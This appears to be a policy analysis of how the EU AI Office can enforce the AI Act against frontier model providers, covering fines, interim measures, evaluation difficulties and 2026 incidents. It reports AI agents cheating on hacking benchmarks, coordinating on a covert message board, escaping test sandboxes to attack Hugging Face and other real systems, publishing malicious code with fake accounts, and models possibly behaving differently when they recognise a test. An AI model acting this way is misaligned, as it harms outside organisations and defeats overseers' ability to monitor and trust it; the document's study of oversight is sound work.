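The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, on the day it ends. The five years restart each time the Commission requests information or model access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. If Alder gave a misleading answer in June 2027, the Commission would have until June 2032 to fine it. A further request in March 2031 would extend that to March 2036, and another in 2035 would extend it only to June 2037. Time spent in court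 doesn't count towards the limit. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

A provider can challenge any of the Commission's decisions under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend a decision. If the Commission ordered Alder to withdraw Alder 2, Alder would have to ask the Court to suspend the order or comply while the case continued.

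### The dispute over interim measures

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach. If a gang were using Alder 2 to shut down hospitals, and Alder seemed to have skipped the required tests, the Commission could act before completing an investigation.

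CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that the Commission has no such power over models. In its view, the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allow these measures only against AI systems, so the implementing regulation could not extend them to models. It asked the Commission to remove the provision, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give providers a right to be heard. The Commission kept the provision without adding either safeguard.

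CCIA Europe represents companies that would benefit from a weaker regulator, but its argument has some force. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Banning a model before any proceedings begin is hard to describe as a detail of either. Lawmakers used the Act itself to give the AI Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" over certain AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*), but they did not do the same for models.

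The Commission's best reply is probably that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings, so interim measures only let it use an existing power sooner. It could also avoid the dispute by using Article 93 directly, which might be safer because Article 101 doesn't list ignoring an interim measure as a ground for a fine.

The missing right to be heard may matter less than CCIA Europe suggests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that model providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation where needed. Those rights include a hearing before a decision, except in urgent cases.

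Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, supports the power and wants it to go further. The Commission can use it only until proceedings open, which Uuk calls "an arbitrary constraint" because an investigation could take a long time and reveal new dangers. The Commission is not known to have used the power, so the courts have not had a chance to rule on the question.

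### Would withdrawal stop an attack?

Suppose a gang outside Europe is using Alder 2 to attack German hospitals, and the Commission orders Alder to withdraw the model from the EU. The gang keeps its access, because the order only stops Alder from offering the model there. The hospitals' security staff lose theirs, so withdrawal alone could leave the hospitals slightly worse off.

Better safeguards for users everywhere would help more. If 100 accounts are attacking European organisations and only five of them belong to people in the EU, withdrawal closes those five at most, and their owners may get back in through a foreign reseller. If Alder instead improved its monitoring worldwide and caught 60% of attackers, it would close 60 accounts. (These numbers are invented.)

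The Commission could argue that safeguards for European accounts alone would not deal with the systemic risk, since attacks on Europe can come from anywhere. Alder might object to the EU regulating its service to customers in other countries. But if Alder refused to change the model worldwide, it would risk losing the European market.

Withdrawal from the EU market could cost Alder far more than a fine. If it earns a quarter of its €20 billion turnover in the EU, it would lose more than €600 million in sales after about six weeks. The threat of withdrawal may therefore be more useful than withdrawal itself. The threat is weaker against a company with few European customers, and weaker still against one that gives its model away.

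Once a company has published a model's parameters, the Commission can make it take down its download page but can't recall the copies on other websites and users' computers. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable", especially for open-source models. The Commission could still fine the company, which might make it more careful with its next model.

An order to keep an open model off the market would have to come before release to be of much use. The Model Report may arrive too late, so the AI Office would need earlier evidence that the model was dangerous, perhaps from the provider's framework, a compliance dialogue or a whistleblower.

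Fines may also come too late to reduce the risk from a particular model. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If a case about Alder 2 took that long, open models might well match its hacking capabilities before the Commission reached a decision.

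## Why is it hard to evaluate a model that the regulator does not control?

The Commission needs evidence before it can order a company to change a model, and the company holds most of that evidence. The company knows how to get the best results from its model, chooses which version outsiders see, and can release a new version while a test is still running. The AI Office has been able to demand access since August 2026, but access does not give it the company's experience with the model, and the power may not apply to a model that the company keeps out of Europe.

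### The Mythos access episode

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding software flaws. It let selected organisations use a preview under Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before similar models became common. The first participants were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The UK's AISI could also test the model, but no EU body could.

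*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission tried for weeks to get access to the model, without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

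At that point the AI Office could ask for documents or access to a model, but could not yet require either. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the Office's powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and request access for the EU (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The offer did not include the AI Office, which supervises Anthropic.

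Anthropic had also only offered the EU access to Mythos, and an ENISA spokesperson told Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, that "the conditions are still being agreed". The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also discussed how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos, which matters if an agency wants to test its own unpatched software with the model.

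In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that even Anthropic's staff outside the US could not use Fable 5. According to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026), Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

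Reports differ on when ENISA first used Mythos. Euronews wrote in early July that the agency had restricted access through Project Glasswing. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners got the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* says ENISA had received access before, so it may have had an earlier version in July. By 10 September, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

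ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA's tests are not an evaluation under the AI Act. But the agency supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, so what it learns may be useful there.

The August powers would have helped, but perhaps less than Regnier suggested. Anthropic could have argued that a preview for a closed group of mostly American organisations was not on the EU market. During the June ban, American law would also have forbidden the access that EU law required. A company facing that conflict would probably obey its own government and contest any EU fine.

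### What the provider knows

A provider's engineers spend months with a model before anyone outside sees it. They learn which tools it uses well, which instructions it handles badly and when it stops a task too early. An outside tester has a few weeks to learn the same things.

Suppose Alder's engineers have built a tool that lets Alder 2 break into a test network in 25% of runs. The AI Office uses standard tools and gets 9%. Its figure is lower mostly because it did not have Alder's tool, but people may find that figure reassuring and trust it more than Alder's own because it comes from an independent source.

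Outside evaluators often rely on the provider for part of their evidence. In September 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, examined the ability of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to do AI research. It had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and the model's result on one task. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information.

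The provider may also have a stronger model than the one on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses its coverage of unreleased models and the review before a model goes into internal use. The AI Act mostly does not apply to models still in development, so the AI Office could spend months evaluating a public model while the company already uses its successor internally.

The AI Office can request information it lacks, but it has to know what to ask for. If it asks for the results in Alder's Model Report, Alder can answer truthfully without mentioning a tool that its engineers built a week after the report. A request for every tool anyone at Alder has used to test the model's hacking skills is harder to avoid, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

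### Safeguards that hide a model's abilities

Anthropic offers one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Vetted users can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both explains that Fable 5.1's filters will also block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin.

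A regulator that tested only Fable 5.1 for hacking skill would mostly measure the model's filters and learn little about what someone could do with a vetted user's account.

The Commission can now demand a version without these restrictions, but such a version is more dangerous to test. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards, as was then normal for its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

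In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm, and AISI has since improved its isolation and monitoring. AISI had been testing frontier models for more than two years when the incident happened. The AI Office has less experience and would need facilities at least as secure as AISI's, or it could cause the kind of incident that providers have to report to it.

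### A model that changes after the test

Outside testers often see an unfinished version of a model, and its training, filters and tools can all change before the results are published. METR published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September, about seven weeks earlier.

A model's filters can also change after release. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, whereas Fable 5 apparently did not. A company can make such a change without retraining the model, and a test of the public version from the week before would then be out of date. Customers can change what a model is able to do, too. If a security firm gives Alder 2 a better memory for what it has already tried, the model may complete attacks that it used to abandon halfway.

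The AI Office can't repeat a full evaluation after every update, but it could run a small standard test. In 30 runs, a model with a 14% success rate would break into the test network about four times and one with a 40% success rate about twelve times, which is a large enough difference to notice. A rise from 14% to 20% would mean about six successes instead of four, which could easily be chance. Small improvements could therefore add up unnoticed over several updates, unless the AI Office compares each version with the original as well as with the previous one.

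### Keeping the test questions secret

A closed model runs on the provider's computers, so the AI Office's test questions could end up in the training data for the next model. There appears to be no public case of a regulator's private test leaking this way. But models do use answers they can find. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the internet for the benchmark's answers and tried to decrypt the evaluation data. A model already trained on the answers would not need to search for them.

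The Commission can order a provider to switch off its logs, but it has to trust that they are off unless it has access to the provider's infrastructure. It can also keep some tasks in reserve. Suppose Alder 3 solves 80% of the tasks that the AI Office used on Alder 2 but only 50% of equally difficult tasks that the Office has never sent to anyone. Alder 3 has probably seen some of the old tasks, and 50% is the better estimate of its skill. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, and the AI Office can use each reserve task only once or twice before it has to replace it.

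Even if nothing has leaked, a model can distort its score by cheating, which here means exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports this behaviour in all of its capability evaluations. If the answer to a hacking puzzle is in an unprotected file, a model can get full marks without hacking anything, and only someone who examines the transcript will notice.

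### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would in normal use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) discusses how such a model could mislead testers by underperforming on purpose or by appearing to share its developers' aims when it doesn't. It might do so to improve its chances of release, or to avoid further training that would change it.

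In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published this figure on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported it. AISI counted the runs in which the model considered the possibility, so the figure does not show how often the model was sure of it or acted differently. It also does not show how often the model wonders the same thing with real users. If it does so just as often, its behaviour in the test might be quite representative.

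Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts from automated audits. The review linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

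Without that estimate, nobody can correct the results. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and attacks systems outside the test in 0.4% of them. If its suspicions make no difference, the rate in real use may also be about 0.4%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of runs, which means that it misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing. The same test result fits both rates. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%, and they treat considering a test as suspecting one.)

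Models' awareness that they may be in a test has already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour but did not think it had learned much, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from Anthropic's safety report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that, after the incident in AISI's hacking tests, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could awareness of the test.

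In tests of hacking skill, a model's ability to recognise a test mostly makes failures harder to interpret. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back. In tests of how a model behaves, good behaviour becomes hard to interpret, because the model may be behaving well only because it recognised the test.

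The Code's safety margins are meant to cover some of this uncertainty, as Apollo Research (2026) points out. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, or run the same task in an obviously artificial setting and a convincing one and compare the results. But the more a cyber test network looks like a real company's, the harder it may be for the model to detect when it has left that network and started attacking a real target.

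### Staff, computers and the comparison with the UK

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, including more than 40 in its safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Whether that is enough depends on how much testing the Office wants to do. If a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, 40 people doing nothing else could complete 32 a year. But they also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, develop tests and help with legal cases. If that left ten people for evaluations, they could complete eight a year, which might not be enough to cover even one busy provider.

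The AI Office is recruiting more staff, though not quickly. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September for about 40 enforcement posts over the course of 2027. The posts depend on the budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel them. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of new evaluators will be well below 40. The technical profiles include people who can assess offensive cyber capabilities or protect model weights.

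The conditions may put off some good candidates. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's standard selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years. Someone who can break into a well-protected network can probably find a better-paid and more secure job elsewhere, though some will prefer public service.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by the time of its first trends report. It tests models before and after release and works with developers to improve their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The AI Office has not published a comparable series of tests on named models.

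AISI's access, however, depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The AI Office has legal powers but much less experience than AISI, so each could benefit from what the other has. But a company may be less open with AISI if it expects the results to reach a regulator that can fine it.

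Computing power is a smaller problem for closed models, because they run on the provider's machines and the access decision can require the provider to supply enough capacity. To evaluate an open model, the AI Office needs its own computing power. Just loading a model with a trillion parameters would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. The Commission could rent that many. It does not appear to have published how much computing power the AI Office has for evaluations.

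### Models come out faster than decisions

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported. The next day, METR recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2.

A provider gets at least three weeks to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, but the whole procedure takes much longer. Suppose the AI Office gives Alder four weeks to answer a request for information, then spends three weeks reading the answer, two weeks consulting the AI Board and adopting an access decision, and six weeks running the tests. With three weeks for Alder's reply to the findings, that makes 18 weeks, even if Alder never asks for more time and the Commission takes no time to write its findings and decision.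 The system card for Mythos 5.2 was out by 9 November, about ten weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1. At that pace, the tested model would already have one successor by the time of the decision, and a second would be nearly due.

A finding about an older model is still useful if the case is about how a company works. If Alder stopped its hacking tests on Alder 2 too early, it will probably make the same mistake with Alder 3 and Alder 4. An old test result can also serve as a rough minimum for newer models, since they are usually at least as good at hacking as the ones they replace.

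The delay is a bigger problem when the AI Office is assessing whether a particular model is safe to have on the market this month. It can save time by starting a systemic-risk evaluation without first requesting information, or by agreeing safeguards with the provider. It could also have tests, contracts and secure computers ready for the next model. In the example, that might reduce the 18 weeks by a third, but Alder would still need time to reply.

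### Models that anyone can download

Most of the obstacles described so far do not apply to open-weight models. The AI Office does not need permission to test one. It can run the model on its own computers, keep its questions secret, train away the refusals and try as many tools as it likes. The weights it tested also stay the same afterwards, though others may publish modified copies.

Chang (2026) reported in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU was already testing Chinese open-weight models in October 2026 to learn what they could and could not do. Chang's summary does not identify the body running the tests, so they may be unrelated to the AI Office or to enforcement.

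The Commission can't respond to an evaluation result by recalling copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The result can still help defenders prepare and support a case against the developer.

The developer may also be out of the regulator's reach. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that enforcement against the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the duty to appoint an EU representative means little once copies of the weights are circulating, because no representative controls them. A representative can pass on letters and documents, but someone in China or the US still has to answer them. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, bank account or paying customers in Europe. It has more influence over European firms that host the model or build it into their products, but that does not give it more influence over the developer's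 tests.

### Models that stay out of Europe

A company can also avoid the AI Office by not releasing a model in the EU or by releasing it there late, though it may have other reasons for doing so. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at first and said it was working with the US government to expand access to others.

If a model is not on the EU market, its provider has no clear duty to send the AI Office a Model Report or let it test the model. Europeans still face some of the risk, because attackers can use the model from anywhere.

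The AI Office might have a good argument for testing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. If Fable 5.1 is on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model is on the market and that the Commission may therefore test Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. No court has ruled on this. If the argument succeeded, a cautious company might keep both versions out of Europe.

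The Commission is preparing for lost access in other ways. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the access blueprint from the Commission's July action plan is to include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, and the Commission will explore joint funding or purchasing with member states. A large group of buyers may persuade a company to sell, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when the US government made the decision.

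### Evaluators who need the provider

The AI Office can hire outside experts to make up for its small staff, but those experts often depend on the companies too, and not only for money. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, but it still needed Anthropic to give it early access to the model. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, and nothing suggests that Anthropic changed a conclusion. But an evaluator that wants access to the company's next model has a reason to avoid arguing over wording.

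An evaluation for the AI Office removes part of this pressure, since the Commission can compel access and the provider has no right to edit the result. Some pressure remains because the same experts may want to work with the provider again the following year. The Commission could offer them longer contracts so that they need the provider less. It could also train more of its own evaluators, who would at least be working for the regulator while they gained experience.

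### Should the AI Office run its own tests or audit the providers'?

CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself, without relying on what developers say about their own models. It points to the weeks ENISA spent asking a private American laboratory for access to Mythos. On this view, a regulator that only reads other people's results can't know what they left out. If Alder never tried 50 attempts in a row, for example, the regulator has no transcript of them to audit. It is also harder to train a model for a regulator's private tests, and the people who run them don't own shares in Alder.

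The case for auditing is that Alder already has the best tools, computers and engineers, and the law makes it responsible for using them properly. Instead of running its own tests, the AI Office could check whether Alder used realistic tools, ran enough attempts, stopped too early or overlooked a fault in the test. A small team can audit many more models than it can test. Auditing also avoids handling a version of the model without safeguards, which went wrong even for AISI. A weak test by the AI Office could do harm, because Alder could quote the 9% in its defence.

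METR's work on Mythos 5.2 offers some support for auditing, since METR considers its later assessment, which used more internal information, the better guide to the broader question. But Anthropic chose to share that information. An audit of an unwilling company would depend on how well the AI Office phrased its requests and how good the company's records were.

The AI Office could combine methods by auditing all providers and repeating a few of their tests, chosen at random after the providers report their results. Suppose a provider reports ten cyber tests for each model, and one is misleading. If the AI Office repeats two of the ten, it has a 20% chance of picking the misleading one. Over five models, its chance of picking at least one misleading test rises to 67%, which may be enough to make the provider careful. Repeating a test exactly also takes less skill than designing a new one,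 because the provider has to hand over its tools and settings.

Repeating Alder's tests at random would not reveal a test that Alder should have run but didn't, so the AI Office would still need some tests of its own, especially for closed models that look close to a dangerous threshold. It would also have to test open models whose developers don't cooperate, because there may be nothing to audit. Auditing is probably the better use of the safety unit's time until the planned EU evaluation capacity is ready in 2027, provided that some of its staff keep running tests. People who have never run a long hacking test will find it hard to spot what is wrong with Alder's.

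## What did the AI Office's first cases in 2026 show?

The AI Office's first major cases concern AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. By early December 2026, the Commission had demanded information from both companies but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The Commission may struggle to fine them, because the AI Act exempts much of the testing done before a model is released.

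### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents had carried out the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

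OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment with restricted internet access. In a blog post quoted by DW, OpenAI says the models used a lot of computing power to find a way onto the open internet "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at the company for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on all of it. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents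 that were supposed to work separately helped each other on an improvised message board. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of them joined in. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators had little time, and OpenAI chose the dates that counted as part of the incident. Some of what happened earlier came out on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees reconstructed the events at a security conference. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) reports from their talk that OpenAI had previously found the message board and shut it down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents' coordination, and staff noticed it roughly two months late, when an unrelated outage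 drew their attention to it.

### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six in which Claude models broke into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

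The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environments. A different model was involved in each incident, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
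- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The pattern is very weak evidence because each of the two newer models had only one run.

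Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it was able to reach had noticed the break-ins. US lawmakers complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. There were only six such runs in 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. The AI Office would almost certainly not have found any in the handful of random samples in a Model Report.

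### Hacking without a hacker

The Code of Practice lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. Experts cited by Tech Policy Press saw both in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for.

Most safeguards against cyber offence, such as refusals and account monitoring, are designed to stop a human attacker. They would not have helped here, since the developers were running the agents in their own tests and had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Better isolation could have helped, as could someone watching the tests closely enough to stop them.

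The models also did not need goals of their own to cause these incidents. OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. Models have cheated on tests for years, mostly without harming anyone outside the laboratory, but an agent that is good at hacking can cheat by breaking into another company's computers. A model's score on a hacking test is therefore also a guide to how securely the test needs to be isolated.

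A provider that assesses the two risks separately could miss this. Alder, the imaginary provider, might consider the hacking risk acceptable because only vetted defenders can use Alder 2's full abilities. It might also consider the risk of losing control acceptable because Alder 2 shows no sign of seeking power. Neither assessment would cover the possibility that Alder 2 attacks a hospital to get a better score.

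The term "loss of control" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to give the model the right aims. That description is reasonable for a model that believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after working out that the company was real. In two of the four runs, however, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

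### What did the companies report?

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. By their account, OpenAI first contacted the Commission by 21 July and Anthropic by 30 July.

The duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces. Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, so if they counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, the Code's five-day deadline for a first report ran out on 29 July, the day before Anthropic made them public. There appears to be no public record of the exact day it told the Commission, or of whether it filed a formal report or only briefed officials.

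More incidents at OpenAI came to light in September:

| Incident | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Yes |
| Agents use a dormant German wiki to exchange messages (spring) | Accounts conflict |
| Agents flood RubyGems, a public software registry (May) | No, as of 18 September |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal (June) | OpenAI has not said |

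The wiki case is the most confusing of these. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents occupied the wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. The article says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both articles refer to a Commission warning from early September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood what the Commission said about this case.

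The Commission was clearer about RubyGems. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Independent researchers had revealed the incident in September and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

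If OpenAI's description is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. But outsiders also discovered the wiki, and Hugging Face detected the attack on itself before OpenAI said anything publicly. A duty to report has little effect if the company doesn't notice the incident or decides it wasn't serious.

### Is a cyberattack a "serious incident"?

Even the Hugging Face attack may not have met the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) covers the same kinds of harm as the Code's reporting deadlines, except that it doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. In the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch find that harm to property is the only category that could plausibly apply. But "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

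The gap exists because lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models. The Commission's guidelines fill it by counting serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording could cover only attacks on the model, but Bastians and Herbosch think it also covers attacks by the model, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies out its own parameters. The Code supports this reading more directly, because it asks signatories to report a serious breach if their model's involvement led to it.

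OpenAI signed the Code, so it would find it awkward to argue that it had no reason to report the Hugging Face attack. A company that hasn't signed could rely on the Act's wording in court.

US law might not have required a report. Most of the reportable categories in California's frontier AI law depend on physical harm, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law will often not cover an agent that escapes its test and commits a cyberattack. The EU's regulator can share some of what it learns from incident reports with its American counterparts.

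### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, about three weeks after its powers began. Accounts of who received which questions differ. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had been asked about security, and more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to the Reuters story in Dunya News, more than 30 companies got the safety questions, and the copyright questions came later.

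Virkkunen's version is probably the most reliable. It is the most specific, and it explains that some companies got no security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Companies got copyright questions if they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. The "more than 30" figure therefore shouldn't be read as 30 investigations into dangerous models. The Commission also sent requests to Chinese companies.

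The security questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the Commission also wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

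### The October requests and the Scientific Panel

In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made this public on 14 October.

The Scientific Panel contributed questions. It had held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, and besides the incidents it discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing and whether AI could speed up its own development. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the requests asked the companies about:

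- all instances in which their models had breached containment
- whether the EU was affected
- what they had since changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices

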